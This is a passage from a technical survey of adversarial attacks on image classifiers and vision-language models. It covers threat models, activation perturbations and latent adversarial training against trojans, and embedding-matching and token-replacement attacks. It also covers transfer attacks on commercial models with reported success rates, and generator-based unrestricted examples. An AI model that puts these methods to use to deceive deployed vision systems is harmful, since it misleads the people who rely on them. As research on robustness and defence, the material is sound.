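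*LipSim* (2023) uses a network that imitates DreamSim but is built so that its embedding can never move further than the image does in $\ell_2$. This stricter limit makes a mathematical guarantee possible, but it lowers the network's agreement with people, which Croce and colleagues measured at 85% to 89% for its three versions.

### Projected displacement

Another way to improve on a norm is to consider where a perturbation leads. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, proposed such a threat model in 2025 and called it projected displacement. For an image $x$, they take stored training images $\tilde{x}$ from other classes and call the direction from $x$ to each one unsafe, because going far enough along it changes the correct label. The threat of a perturbation is its largest movement in any unsafe direction, relative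 to half the distance to the stored image:

$$d_{PD}(x, \delta) = \max_{\tilde{x}} \frac{\max(\langle \delta, u \rangle, 0)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\|\tilde{x} - x\|_2}, \qquad u = \frac{\tilde{x} - x}{\|\tilde{x} - x\|_2}.$$

Here $\langle \delta, u \rangle$ is the length of the perturbation's component along $u$. Moving an image halfway to an image of another class gives a threat of at least 1. Random noise is nearly perpendicular to most unsafe directions, so it can be large in pixel distance and still have a low threat. The permitted set has flat sides, so an attack such as PGD can easily project onto it.

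Muthukumar and colleagues altered a picture of rose hips in four ways, each with a largest pixel change of 240/255. Stronger colours had a threat of 0.38, random noise 0.82, motion blur 1.30, and a change that gave the picture a different label 3.16. A threshold of 1 would therefore exclude the motion blur, even though the fruit is still recognisable.

Small edits that change the label are harder for this threat model to handle. The paper's tests represented label-changing perturbations by the differences between whole photographs of different classes, which are far larger than the removal of one object. The component of a perturbation along any direction is at most the perturbation's length, so removing the tennis ball has a threat of at most $23.2 \times 2 / \|\tilde{x} - x\|_2$. That is below 1 whenever the stored images are more than 46.4 away, a typical difference of about 0.12 per value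 in a 224 by 224 pixel photograph. Unrelated photographs usually differ by more than that, in which case the removal of the ball would count as safe.

Muthukumar and colleagues also tested robust ImageNet classifiers with a limit of 16/255 on both the $\ell_\infty$ norm and the projected threat. Compared with limiting the norm alone, this raised the best classifier's accuracy from 25% to 32% and the lowest-ranked one's from 4% to 17%. Some of the increase may come from a weaker attack, because they ran a standard $\ell_\infty$ attack and projected its result afterwards instead of searching within the permitted set.

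### Perturbing activations directly

Activation perturbations skip the image entirely. Following the notation of *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025), a paper on language models, split the network into an early part $f$, which turns the input into activations, and a later part $g$, which turns activations into an output. The perturbation is a vector $\eta$ that the experimenter adds between them, and the worst one within a radius $r$ solves

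$$\max_{\|\eta\| \leq r}\ \text{loss}\big(g(f(x) + \eta),\, y\big).$$

Latent adversarial training trains the network on such perturbations, just as ordinary adversarial training uses perturbed images. Szegedy and colleagues tried a version in 2013. They kept a pool of adversarial examples for each layer's output, replaced them continually as the network changed, and used them to train the layers above. A small MNIST network reached a test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for weight decay alone and about 1.3% with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. The improvement over weight decay is about 40 fewer mistakes on the 10,000 test digits. Perturbing the layer outputs was essential to the gain, and perturbing the higher layers seemed to help most. The test digits were unaltered, so the results show better generalisation but not resistance to attack.

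*Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) found that networks trained against pixel attacks still had inner layers that were easy to disturb. Training on perturbations of those layers improved both robustness and test accuracy on several datasets. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) used the method against attacks not seen in training and against trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted in a model. On image and text tasks, it usually outperformed ordinary adversarial training on both new attacks and clean data. They reason that inner layers represent abstract concepts, so perturbing those layers can set off a failure without anyone having to find the input that causes it.

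The same freedom makes activation perturbations a pessimistic measure of robustness. Suppose $r$ is large enough to cover every activation vector that the attacker can produce within the pixel budget. Then

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \leq \epsilon} \text{loss}\big(g(f(x + \delta)), y\big)\ \leq\ \max_{\|\eta\| \leq r} \text{loss}\big(g(f(x) + \eta), y\big),$$

because the right-hand side searches a larger set. A network that passes the activation test is safe from the pixel attack, but a network that fails it may be safe too.

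For the two-pixel encoder with a Euclidean budget of 0.05, the reachable embeddings fill an ellipse with semi-axes 0.5 and 0.005. The smallest disc that covers this ellipse has a radius of 0.5 and 100 times the area. An activation perturbation within this disc can change the embedding coordinate for the right pixel by 0.5. No image can do this, because the pixel would have to change by 5. A classifier that relies on that coordinate may therefore fail the activation test without being vulnerable to any image.

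In real networks, many activation vectors don't correspond to any image. A layer that sets negative values to zero never outputs a negative number, but a perturbation added to its output can easily create one. VGG's first layer also turns 150,528 pixel values into about 3.2 million activations, so the outputs of real images occupy only a small part of that space.

The test is pessimistic only if the radius is large enough. With $r = 0.1$ in the two-pixel example, it would miss the left-pixel attack, which moves the embedding by 0.5. Multiplying the pixel budget by the network's stretch limit gives a radius that is guaranteed to be large enough, but with AlexNet's limit of about 790,000, that radius is so large that no useful network could pass. Experimenters therefore have to choose $r$ by other means, and a success rate at an arbitrary radius is weak evidence about attacks on images. Showing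 that a damaging activation vector is a real threat requires finding an image that produces that vector or one close to it.

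## Attacks that make one image's embedding match another's

In an embedding-matching attack, the attacker changes the pixels of a source image until the network's activation vector for it is close to that of a chosen real image, even though the two images look different.

### Matching a layer's output

The attack first appeared in November 2015, in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (Sabour, Cao and colleagues, 2015). Let $x_s$ be the source image, $x_t$ the target image and $\phi_k(x)$ the output of layer $k$. The attack solves

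$$\min_{x'}\ \|\phi_k(x') - \phi_k(x_t)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x_s\|_\infty < \epsilon.$$

In most experiments, Sabour and colleagues let each pixel value change by at most 10 on the 0-to-255 scale. They used a version of L-BFGS, the optimiser used in the 2013 attack, that keeps every pixel within bounds. Most of their results are for the last hidden layer of Caffenet, a close relative of AlexNet. This layer outputs 4,096 numbers.

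This objective doesn't use labels, but for 100 random pairs of ImageNet photographs, Caffenet gave the altered image the target's label 95% of the time and never gave it the source's label. Several other networks gave the target's label 97% to 100% of the time. The researchers found no visible trace of the target in any altered natural photograph.

The match was measured by dividing the altered image's distance from the target by the source image's distance from the target, both in the layer's output. For Caffenet's last hidden layer, this ratio averaged 0.32 at a budget of 5 steps, 0.12 at 10 steps and 0.05 at 25. Layers close to the input were harder to match, and the ratio for the second convolutional layer was still 0.66 at 10 steps.

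A short distance does not prove that the new vector looks natural, since it could lie slightly to one side of the region that real images occupy. Sabour and colleagues therefore compared it with the vectors of real images near the target:

1. They found the three nearest neighbours of the altered image and of the target. In Caffenet, the two had all three neighbours in common for 71% of pairs and at least two for 95%. In five other networks, all three matched for 72% to 91% of pairs.
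2. They fitted a Gaussian distribution, centred on the target, to 15 of the target's 20 nearest neighbours. They then checked how probable it made the altered image, the five remaining neighbours and ten more distant ones.
3. They compared directions. An outlier sees all the other points in roughly the same direction, while a point among them sees them all around it.

With $x_1, \dots, x_k$ as the 15 reference vectors, $g$ as the target's vector and $z$ as the vector under test, the third measure is

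$$\Omega(z, g) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\langle x_i - z,\ x_i - g \rangle}{\|x_i - z\|\,\|x_i - g\|}.$$

It equals 1 if the directions from $z$ are the same as those from $g$. On the second and third tests, the altered images scored like ordinary members of the target's neighbourhood. This is largely because their embeddings almost coincide with the target's, and any vector that close must score almost as well as the target. The altered image was usually much nearer to the target than real images of that class were to their own nearest neighbours.

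### How this differs from flipping a label

An attack on a label only has to cross a decision boundary, and the region that belongs to a label can be huge, so the resulting embedding may be unlike that of any real image with the label. When Sabour and colleagues ran the 2013 attack for comparison, its examples were not close to their nearest neighbours in the new class, and a Gaussian fitted to those neighbours described the examples poorly.

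The two attacks also differ in which units they activate. In networks like Caffenet, most units output zero for any given image, so one can compare which units are active for two images. The table shows the overlap in active units between the altered image and its source, which is the number of units active for both divided by the number active for either.

| Layer | Embedding-matching attack | Label attack |
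|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 78% | 94% |
| Third | 60% | 85% |
| Fifth | 33% | 70% |
| Last hidden layer | 12% | 39% |

An embedding-matching attack leaves little of the source image's activity in the later layers, whereas a label attack leaves much of it alongside the activity that changes the label. After an embedding-matching attack, systems that use the embedding for something other than classification, such as a search engine, a face matcher or a language model, receive a vector close to the target's.

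To investigate why the attack works, Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with its linear approximation at the source image and solved the same problem. This never reduced the distance to the target's embedding below 80% of its original value, while the full attack cut it to half or less for layers as early as the second convolutional layer. The linear approximation therefore describes the first small step well, but not the full change in the embedding at these perturbation budgets.

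They also attacked an untrained Caffenet with random orthonormal weights. The ratio at 10 steps was again 0.12 for the last hidden layer, so an attacker can match embeddings even when they contain no learned evidence about classes. This is compatible with the relabelling experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, in which matched images did contain such evidence, because those experiments used a trained network.

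The attack sometimes failed. On some low-resolution pictures and handwritten characters, it needed a budget so large that traces of the target became visible. On a network fine-tuned to recognise photographic styles, the search often stopped before reaching the target's vector in the last hidden layer.

### Face recognition and LOTS

A face recognition system at a door can't rely on labels, because it has to recognise people who were not in the network's training data. Instead, it stores an average embedding for each enrolled person and accepts a visitor whose embedding is close enough to one of these averages. *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019) includes the 2015 method among the attacks on such systems, under the name "deep features attack".

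Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, replaced L-BFGS with simple gradient steps. Their method, layerwise origin-target synthesis, computes the gradient of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|t - \phi_k(x)\|_2^2$$

with respect to the image and repeatedly moves the image a little way down it. The goal $t$ can be any vector, such as the average embedding of several photographs of one person. The attack has no fixed pixel budget. It stops when the system accepts the image, and it counts as a failure if that takes more than 500 steps, by which point the changes were usually plain to see.

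Rozsa and colleagues took one photograph each of 12 people, six of whom were not in the network's training data, and tried to alter each photograph to pass for each of about 2,600 people in a large face dataset. They set the acceptance threshold so that one in a thousand unaltered impostors would pass. The systems that compared embeddings were easier to fool than the same network used as an ordinary classifier. Even against the classifier, the attacks failed for only 41 to 45 target identities per attacker, less than 2% of the total, and these were largely the same identities each time.

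### CLIP and the reuse of one encoder

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, made embeddings far more widely useful. It has an image encoder $f$ and a text encoder $g$ whose outputs are vectors of the same length. Training takes a batch of $B$ pictures $x_i$ with their captions $c_i$ and minimises

$$-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \log \frac{\exp\big(\cos(f(x_i), g(c_i))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} \exp\big(\cos(f(x_i), g(c_j))/\tau\big)},$$

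together with the same expression with pictures and captions swapped. Here $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and $\tau$ is a number that controls how sharply the loss separates good matches from bad ones. The loss is small when each picture's vector points in nearly the same direction as its own caption's vector and away from the others. A photograph of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog" therefore end up close together in one shared space. An attacker can then use a sentence as the target, by changing a picture so that $\cos(f(x + \delta), g(c))$ rises for a chosen caption $c$.

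Many vision-language models start with an image encoder of this kind. The encoder turns the picture into a sequence of vectors, called visual tokens, each corresponding to one part of the picture. A small connecting network converts the tokens into a form that the language model can take as input alongside the words of the question. The language model never receives the pixels, so if an attacker could match a target picture's visual tokens exactly, the language model would answer every question as it would for the target, however capable it was.

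Training a good image encoder is expensive, so developers reuse existing ones. According to *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack* (2026), LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-1.6, OpenFlamingo and one version of BLIP-2 all use the same CLIP encoder, and InstructBLIP shares a different one with another version of BLIP-2. An attacker who has the public encoder has the first stage of every model built on it, without needing their language models. The later task may also matter little. The same paper tested the models on images with an adversarial logo that had been optimised only for classification. In visible-light pictures, the logo's target object appeared in 30% of the models' captions and 23% of their answers about which objects were present. In infrared pictures, the rates were 41% and 47%.

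Two papers from 2023 established the approach. AttackVLM matched a picture's embedding to a target's on public encoders such as CLIP and showed that the result also fooled complete models, including LLaVA and MiniGPT-4. *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* extended the idea to targets of a different kind from the input, so that a picture or a sound could take on the embedding of an unrelated text. AttackVLM is now mainly of historical interest. Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, ran it on 100 image pairs against six commercial models. It succeeded at most once per model. (MLLM, for multimodal large language model, is another name for a vision-language model that can also cover models with other kinds of input.)

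### Replacing an image's content token by token

Most of these attacks match a single vector that summarises the whole image, so the individual tokens can still differ from the target's. Suppose the target has two tokens, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and the summary is their average, $(0.5, 0.5)$. An altered image whose tokens are both $(0.5, 0.5)$ matches the summary exactly, though neither token matches the target's. A language model that takes the separate tokens as input may still receive much of the source image's information.

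Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, a paper from September 2026, closed this gap by matching every token to the target's token at the same position. Their main test model was Qwen3-VL, an open model that passes four sequences of visual tokens, or streams, to its language model. One enters at the input and the other three at early layers, and together they are all the visual information the language model gets. With $f_s^{(i)}(x)$ for token $i$ of stream $s$, $N$ tokens in each stream and $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of streams, the attack solves

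$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon}\ \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|\,N} \sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos\big(f_s^{(i)}(x_s + \delta),\ f_s^{(i)}(x_t)\big).$$

Resizing the target picture to the source's dimensions ensures that token $i$ covers the same region in both.

The test used 469 pairs of photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. The pairs covered 102 categories of main subject, from closely related pairs to very distant ones. For each altered picture, Zhang and colleagues put four questions to the model, each in a new conversation:

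- What is the main object?
- What does the picture show, in one short sentence?
- Is there a [target] in the picture?
- Is there a [source] in the picture?

An attack counted as a full replacement only if the model identified the target as the main object and answered that the target was present and the source was absent. The one-sentence description was not used in scoring because it did not have to mention either object. If the model answered that the target was present but failed at least one of the other two tests, the attack counted as a partial replacement.

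| Budget | Qwen3-VL: target confirmed | Qwen3-VL: full replacement | Qwen2.5-VL: target confirmed | Qwen2.5-VL: full replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 35.0% | 8.7% | 38.8% | 6.8% |
| 4/255 | 80.6% | 38.2% | 79.5% | 33.0% |
| 8/255 | 98.3% | 64.4% | 96.4% | 66.1% |

At 16/255, full replacement reached a 72% success rate on Qwen3-VL. This is close to the result on the older Qwen2.5-VL, which has a different image encoder, and suggests that the result is not specific to one encoder. On LLaVA-1.5, however, the attack had not converged after the 500 steps that Zhang and colleagues allowed, and they report no success rate.

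They compared this with an attack on the output text, which changes the pixels to make the model more likely to answer "What is the main object in this image?" with the target's name. Its rate of full replacement stayed at about 24% as the pixel bound rose from 4/255 to 16/255. It did well on the question it had optimised and on the similar question of whether the target was present, but it rarely made the model deny the source, because its objective did not include the source. The comparison shows that control over one answer does not give control over others. It does not show the limit of output attacks, since an attacker could optimise several questions at once, including the one about the source. Zhang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which an output attack succeeded at a narrower task, making LLaVA produce a fixed string 94% of the time at 4/255.

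A third attack, PA-Attack, had the opposite weakness. Adapted to aim at a target, it matches the encoder's output as a whole, before the connecting stage. It never fully replaced the source with the target on images. As its budget rose from 4/255 to 16/255, the share of pictures in which the model denied the source rose from 7.5% to 31%, but the model named the target in only about 0.5%. Removing the source and inserting the target are therefore separate tasks. Matching every token does both because each token has to leave the source's value to reach the target's.

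Partial replacements made up 42.4% of the token attack's results at 4/255, more than full replacements did. In many of them, the model merged the two pictures into one plausible scene, so a person reading the description would find no contradiction. Zhang and colleagues call this semantic fusion. It also occurred in some full replacements. In one, the model replaced a dog with a tabby cat and described the cat as lying on the sunlit stone steps from the dog's photograph.

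Attacks on video needed even smaller pixel changes than attacks on still images. At 1/255, full replacement reached 35.9% on 128 pairs of five-second clips, and the model confirmed the target in 70.3%. Still images gave almost no full replacements at that limit. The number of frames does not explain the difference, since varying the sampling rate from 0.5 to 4 frames per second changed the success rate by less than eight percentage points at 2/255. The clips came from a different collection with fewer categories, which may explain part of the difference.

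These budgets are low partly because the test conditions favoured the attacker. The attack was white-box and did not have to work on other models or survive compression or rescaling. On video, it also relied on the model sampling exactly the frames that the attacker had changed. Zhang and colleagues chose these conditions to measure how large a perturbation is needed to replace the content, without the extra perturbation needed to make the attack work under other conditions. They conclude that these models seemed resistant at 4/255 and below because earlier attacks were weak. The results support this for the two Qwen models. The exact percentages are less certain than the trend, because a single language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged all the answers and nobody compared its judgements with people's.

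### From public encoders to commercial models

Companies that sell access to vision-language models usually keep the weights secret, so an attacker must compute the perturbation on public encoders and rely on it transferring. In 2015 this worked only partly. When Sabour and colleagues computed images on one network, other networks misclassified 54% of them on average, but usually not as the target. For a chosen target to transfer, the perturbation must have roughly the same effect on encoders that the attacker has never seen.

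Attacks published in 2026 pursue this mainly by matching the target on several encoders at once and under random changes to the picture, so that the perturbation can't depend on the quirks of one encoder. Their other ingredients differ:

- Yuan and colleagues, writing in May 2026, match rapidly varying patterns across the patches of the picture, on the grounds that the slowly varying ones repeat what the summary vector already contains. They also filter fine detail out of the gradient, because much of it is specific to one encoder.
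- Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, group similar patches within each picture and match the groups across the two pictures, with less weight on groups that have no good counterpart. They also vary brightness and colour balance during the search.
- Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, a September 2026 paper, match several late layers instead of only the last one. They had found that a public encoder and the encoder in another model can resemble each other more closely a few layers before the end.

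All three ask the commercial model to describe pictures, and none uses its gradients. Yuan and colleagues and Jia and colleagues tested 1,000 pairs per model at a budget of 16/255. Another language model, GPT-4o, rated how similar the description of the altered picture was to that of the target on a scale from 0 to 1, and the threshold for success was 0.5. This standard is looser than full replacement because the description may still mention the source, and the reported success rate depends on the threshold.

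| Study | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, May 2026 | GPT-5.4: 44.5% | Claude Opus 4.6: 76.8% | Gemini 3 Flash: 50.8% |
| Jia and colleagues, main test | GPT-5.5: 69.6% | Claude Opus 4.8: 82.2% | Gemini 3.5 Flash: 77.6% |
| Jia and colleagues, August 2026 test | GPT-5.6 Sol: 61.4% | Claude Opus 5: 75.6% | Gemini 3.7 Flash: 81.2% |
| Nie and colleagues, September 2026 | GPT-5.4: 77.2% | Claude 4.6: 81.6% | Gemini 3.1: 80.9% |

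Jia and colleagues averaged 75.0% over the six commercial models in their main test and 66.7% over five newer ones in August 2026. Nie and colleagues averaged 77.1% over ten commercial models.

Attack methods account for much of the recent rise in success rates. Yuan and colleagues reached a 44.5% success rate against GPT-5.4, while Nie and colleagues reached 77.2% with the same three CLIP encoders. Differences in scoring could explain part of the gap, but M-Attack, a method from 2025, performed similarly in both studies, with 23.4% in one and 29.1% in the other. The M-Attack paper had reported success rates above 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. The later attacks reversed most of the decline on newer models, which might otherwise suggest that those models had become more robust.

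More reasoning doesn't seem to protect models against these attacks. Yuan and colleagues also tested versions of the three models that reason at length before answering, and success rates rose or fell by less than three percentage points. Nie and colleagues found that greater reasoning effort gave no reliable protection and could even strengthen the attack's effect. These results would make sense if the attack corrupts the encoder's output, because the language model would then be reasoning from visual tokens that already represent the wrong scene.

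These perturbations also withstand more image processing than those in the token-by-token study had to. On a smaller set of 100 pairs per model, Jia and colleagues' average success rate fell only from 85.5% to 80.3% when they saved the images as medium-quality JPEGs. The most effective of the six clean-up methods they tried, a learned filter, reduced it to 58.7%. The trade-off is that the perturbations are visible, since 16/255 is twice the budget at which most people in Redgrave and Czajka's trial noticed a perturbation, though the source image remains easy to recognise.

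### How much the vision encoder decides

The clearest evidence on what determines whether attacks transfer comes from open models. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, built versions of LLaVA with the same language model but different image encoders. They computed untargeted attacks on each version and tested them on the others. The table gives caption quality at a budget of 8/255, measured by CIDEr, which scores agreement with human-written captions. Each column is a tested model, named after its encoder. FARE is an adversarially trained version of CLIP, and the two AdvXL encoders were adversarially trained on a much larger scale.

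| Attack computed on | CLIP | FARE | AdvXL-H | AdvXL-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 126 | 118 | 108 | 110 |
| CLIP | 2 | 114 | 108 | 110 |
| FARE | 45 | 19 | 105 | 105 |
| AdvXL-H | 112 | 97 | 44 | 95 |
| AdvXL-G | 114 | 100 | 93 | 47 |

Every attack damaged captions by far the most in models that used the encoder it was computed on. If the shared language model were the main weakness, each attack should have damaged all the models' captions about equally. The table supports Malik and colleagues' conclusion that transfer is "largely governed by" the choice of vision encoder.

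Their further claim that attacks transfer well within a family of encoders is less well supported. An attack computed on FARE ruined most of the CLIP model's captions, but an attack computed on CLIP hardly affected the FARE model. Attacks computed on one AdvXL encoder hurt captions from the other about as much as captions from models outside the family.

This is compatible with the commercial results, where attacks computed on a few public encoders succeed against many unrelated systems. Malik and colleagues computed each attack on only one encoder, with no more than half the budget, and three of their four encoders had adversarial training. When Yuan and colleagues used one encoder instead of three, their success rates also dropped, to 6% on GPT-5.4, 23% on Claude Opus 4.6 and 14% on Gemini 3 Flash. Perturbations computed on several encoders at once, with a larger budget, can work on other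 kinds of encoders. Yuan and colleagues' attack, computed only on CLIP encoders, succeeded on 57% to 87% of pairs for five open models from several developers, though on only 28% for a sixth, Gemma 3.

Differences between encoders still limit the attacker. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) found that encoders emphasise different regions of the same picture, and that the regions an encoder emphasises by itself differ from those that matter when LLaVA writes its answer. It compared the fifth of the picture most important to an existing encoder attack with the fifth ranked most important by a text-guided method. The overlap (shared area divided by combined area) was 0.13, while two regions of that size chosen at random would score about 0.11. An attack can therefore make many of its changes in parts of the picture that the language model barely uses.

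Developers of commercial models do not publish their encoders, so outsiders can only infer the encoder's role. They cannot check whether attacks succeed more often when the hidden encoder is more like the public ones. The high success rates would make sense if most companies train encoders on similar pictures and captions, which would also fit Li and colleagues' finding that the training method affects transfer more than the architecture does.

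## Attacks that make visible but meaningful changes

A pixel budget rules out most changes to a picture that would leave its correct label the same. Repainting a car, photographing it from the other side or putting a sticker on its door doesn't change the label "car", but each exceeds the usual budgets many times over. An attacker who makes such changes needs some other limit to keep the correct label the same.

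### The case against norm balls

The images within a given pixel distance of an original form a norm ball. Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that robustness inside this ball has little to do with security. Their argument has five steps:

1. Most papers on defences give security as their motive. Well over fifty of them used the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random image from the data and may change it only within a norm ball.
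2. A real attacker wants an error and does not care how it comes about. The limits come from the setting, such as who will look at the picture, what it has to show and what each method costs.
3. In the settings they examined, no attacker needed a change that people could not see.
4. Even for such an attacker, a norm would be the wrong limit. Shifting a photograph by one pixel is hard to notice, but it is usually a large change in every norm.
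5. Robustness within a norm ball therefore has no clear relation to security.

The argument depends mostly on its third step. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or put a bag on it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. An altered licence plate that confuses a traffic camera only sends the photograph to a human reviewer, so a driver would do better with a spray that overexposes the plate in the picture. An impostor at a guarded door would prefer a disguise that also deceives the guard. Each example is persuasive, but together they don't rule out a suitable case, and Gilmer and colleagues allow that one may turn up. Vision-language models come closer than most of their examples because a user may look at a picture before giving it to the model, but the attacker still only needs a picture that looks unsuspicious.

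An attacker can also submit ordinary pictures until the model gets one wrong. Many defences make this easier because they raise the error rate on unaltered images, as adversarial training did on CIFAR-10.

To show how little a norm-ball defence may cover, they attacked Mądry and colleagues' defended MNIST network by changing only background pixels, defined as those more than two pixels from any bright part of the digit. The digits stayed legible, but accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a single random straight line across the image also fooled the network, after a median of six attempts and without any knowledge of the network.

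The main reply comes from Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, and from the paper's account of how the norm ball came into use. An image very close to a labelled one should have the same label, so a tester can score a model on any number of new images without asking people to label them. Nobody has an automatic way to label images farther away. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy meant the norm ball as a toy problem that was easy to score, and hoped that its solution would carry over to harder problems.

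The norm ball is a good minimum test. An attacker who may make any content-preserving change may also make small ones, so a model that fails within a label-preserving budget also fails under the looser rules. Models still fail this test, and at 16/255, Jia and colleagues' attack succeeded about two times in three against the commercial models of August 2026. But passing the test is weak evidence of robustness to larger changes. The 2018 paper concedes that the best solutions train directly on the norm-ball metric and do not seem to generalise to other threat models.

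Goodfellow also objects to treating every loss of ordinary accuracy as a loss of security, because the right trade-off depends on how often an attacker is present. In one of his comparisons, a defended model was better than an undefended one only if attackers who followed the assumed rules were present at least 7.1% of the time.

### Searching a generator's codes

An image generator $G$, which turns a code $z$ into a picture $G(z)$, offers one way to make large changes and keep the class fixed. Many of these attacks use a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which the generator learns by trying to produce pictures that a second network, the discriminator, cannot tell from real ones. If the generator is good, nearby codes give realistic pictures that differ in things like stroke width, shape or lighting. A latent-space attack then works as follows:

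1. Train a generator on pictures of the kind that the classifier handles, or take an existing one.
2. Find the code whose picture best matches the original image.
3. Change the code slightly, generate the new picture and run the classifier on it.
4. Repeat until the classifier's answer changes, staying as close as possible to the starting code.
5. Check that people would still give the new picture the original label.

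Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, trained a second network, the inverter $I$, to recover codes from images. Their attack looks for the nearest code that changes the answer:

$$z^* = \arg\min_{z} \|z - I(x)\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(G(z)) \neq f(x).$$

The search needs only the classifier's predictions. It draws 5,000 random codes close to $I(x)$, widens the range by 0.01 if none of them changes the prediction, and keeps the closest one that does. Dimming the vertical stroke of one handwritten 5 made LeNet, an early digit-recognition network, classify it as a 3. LeNet (98.7% accurate) generally required larger changes than a set of five decision trees (90.5% accurate). Zhao and colleagues suggest using the size of the necessary change to compare classifiers without labelled data.

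The method is weakest at the fifth step. On photographs of churches and towers, the search changed the label from "church" to "tower" by sharpening roofs, narrowing buildings or turning a tree into a tower. Such edits may change the true class, which is why *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018) excludes these images from its own definition.

Searching codes does not guarantee a visible change either. Zheng (2023), in *Latent Magic*, searched the codes of the autoencoder inside Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. One result had an $\ell_\infty$ distance of 0.82 from the original, so at least one pixel value changed by most of the range from black to white, yet Zheng describes the change as almost imperceptible. A latent-space attack is any attack that varies the code, and its result can range from a faint alteration to a different building.

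### Images generated from nothing

An attacker does not have to start from a real image. Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, used a generator $g(z, y)$ that takes a class as well as a code. They drew a random code $z^0$, chose a class $y_s$ for people to see and another class $y_t$ for the classifier to answer, and minimised

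$$-\log f(y_t \mid x') \;+\; a \cdot \text{mean}_i \big[\,|z_i - z_i^0| - \epsilon\,\big]_+ \;-\; b \log c(y_s \mid x').$$

Here $x' = g(z, y_s)$ is the generated picture, $a$ and $b$ are weights, and $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ sets negative values to zero. The first term raises the classifier's confidence in the wrong class. The second keeps the code near its random starting point, because otherwise the search might produce the same picture every time. The third uses a separate classifier, $c$, to keep the picture in its intended class. As *AT-GAN* (2019) points out, a picture that $c$ assigns to the intended class may still look unrealistic to people. Song and colleagues therefore had five people label each picture and took the majority answer.

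Their first test used two MNIST networks with mathematical guarantees against pixel perturbations of up to 0.1. Every generated digit in this test fooled the network by construction, so the success rate is the share that people labeled as intended. It was 86.6% for one network and 88.8% for the other, whereas the guarantees capped the success of pixel attacks at 35.0% and 5.8%. The attack did not break the guarantees, which cover only images close to the given ones. The generator was less reliable for the digit 1, as people recognized only 48.3% and 57.3% of its intended 1s.

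They then attacked three adversarially trained networks. The pixel attacks in the table could change an image only by a limited amount, and any wrong label counted as success, while the generated images had to produce a chosen label.

| Task | Pixel attack success | Generated images, success |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10.4% | 85.2% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 59.9% | 84.2% |
| Male or female face (CelebA) | 20.5% | 91.1% |

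Raising the pixel budget can produce similar success rates, but it damages the picture more. For one of the guaranteed networks, PGD needed a budget of 0.31 to match the success rate of the generated digits. When people were asked to pick the artificial picture out of a pair, they were right 92.9% of the time for PGD and 76.8% for the generated digits. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Most of the generated digits exploited a weakness of one network. Song and colleagues tested other networks on the digits that had fooled the adversarially trained MNIST network and that people had accepted. An undefended network with the same architecture classified 95.1% of them correctly, and the lowest accuracy among the other networks was 77.1%. A meaningful change can therefore exploit a flaw as narrow as those exploited by noise-like changes.

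The search may work for the same reason that pixel attacks do. If the classifier's score is roughly linear in the code, many small changes to the code add up. But the code has far fewer numbers to change than an image does. In Zhao and colleagues' church generator it has 128, so the worst direction is at most $\sqrt{128} \approx 11$ times as effective as a random one, compared with 388 times for the pixels of a typical photograph. This may be part of why latent-space attacks tend to need larger changes.

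*Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) trains the generator itself against the target classifier. After training, each new example takes only one pass through the network. The method had a success rate of 80%, close to that of the fixed generator, and also worked at ImageNet scale.

### On-manifold adversarial examples

If natural images lie on a manifold, as in the dimpled manifold account, a perfect generator would produce only points on it. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, used this idea to separate two kinds of error. An on-manifold adversarial example $\tilde{x}$ is one that the classifier gets wrong although the original label $y$ is still the most probable one under the true distribution of images:

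$$f(\tilde{x}) \neq y, \qquad p(y \mid \tilde{x}) > p(y' \mid \tilde{x}) \ \text{ for every other label } y'.$$

Nobody knows $p$ for real photographs. Stutz and colleagues therefore trained a separate encoder and decoder for each class and searched near an image's code $z$:

$$\max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty \leq \eta} \text{loss}\big(f(\text{dec}(z + \zeta)),\, y\big).$$

The limit $\eta$ keeps the new picture similar to the original but does not guarantee that its class stays the same. Instead, the method assumes that a decoder trained only on 5s will always produce a 5.

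They could be sure of this in one dataset, which they built from the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. Its code consists of the letter, the font and the amounts of shifting, shearing, scaling and rotation. The assumption sometimes failed with learned decoders. One attack on an "A" produced an irregular shape, and most of the altered faces were not very realistic.

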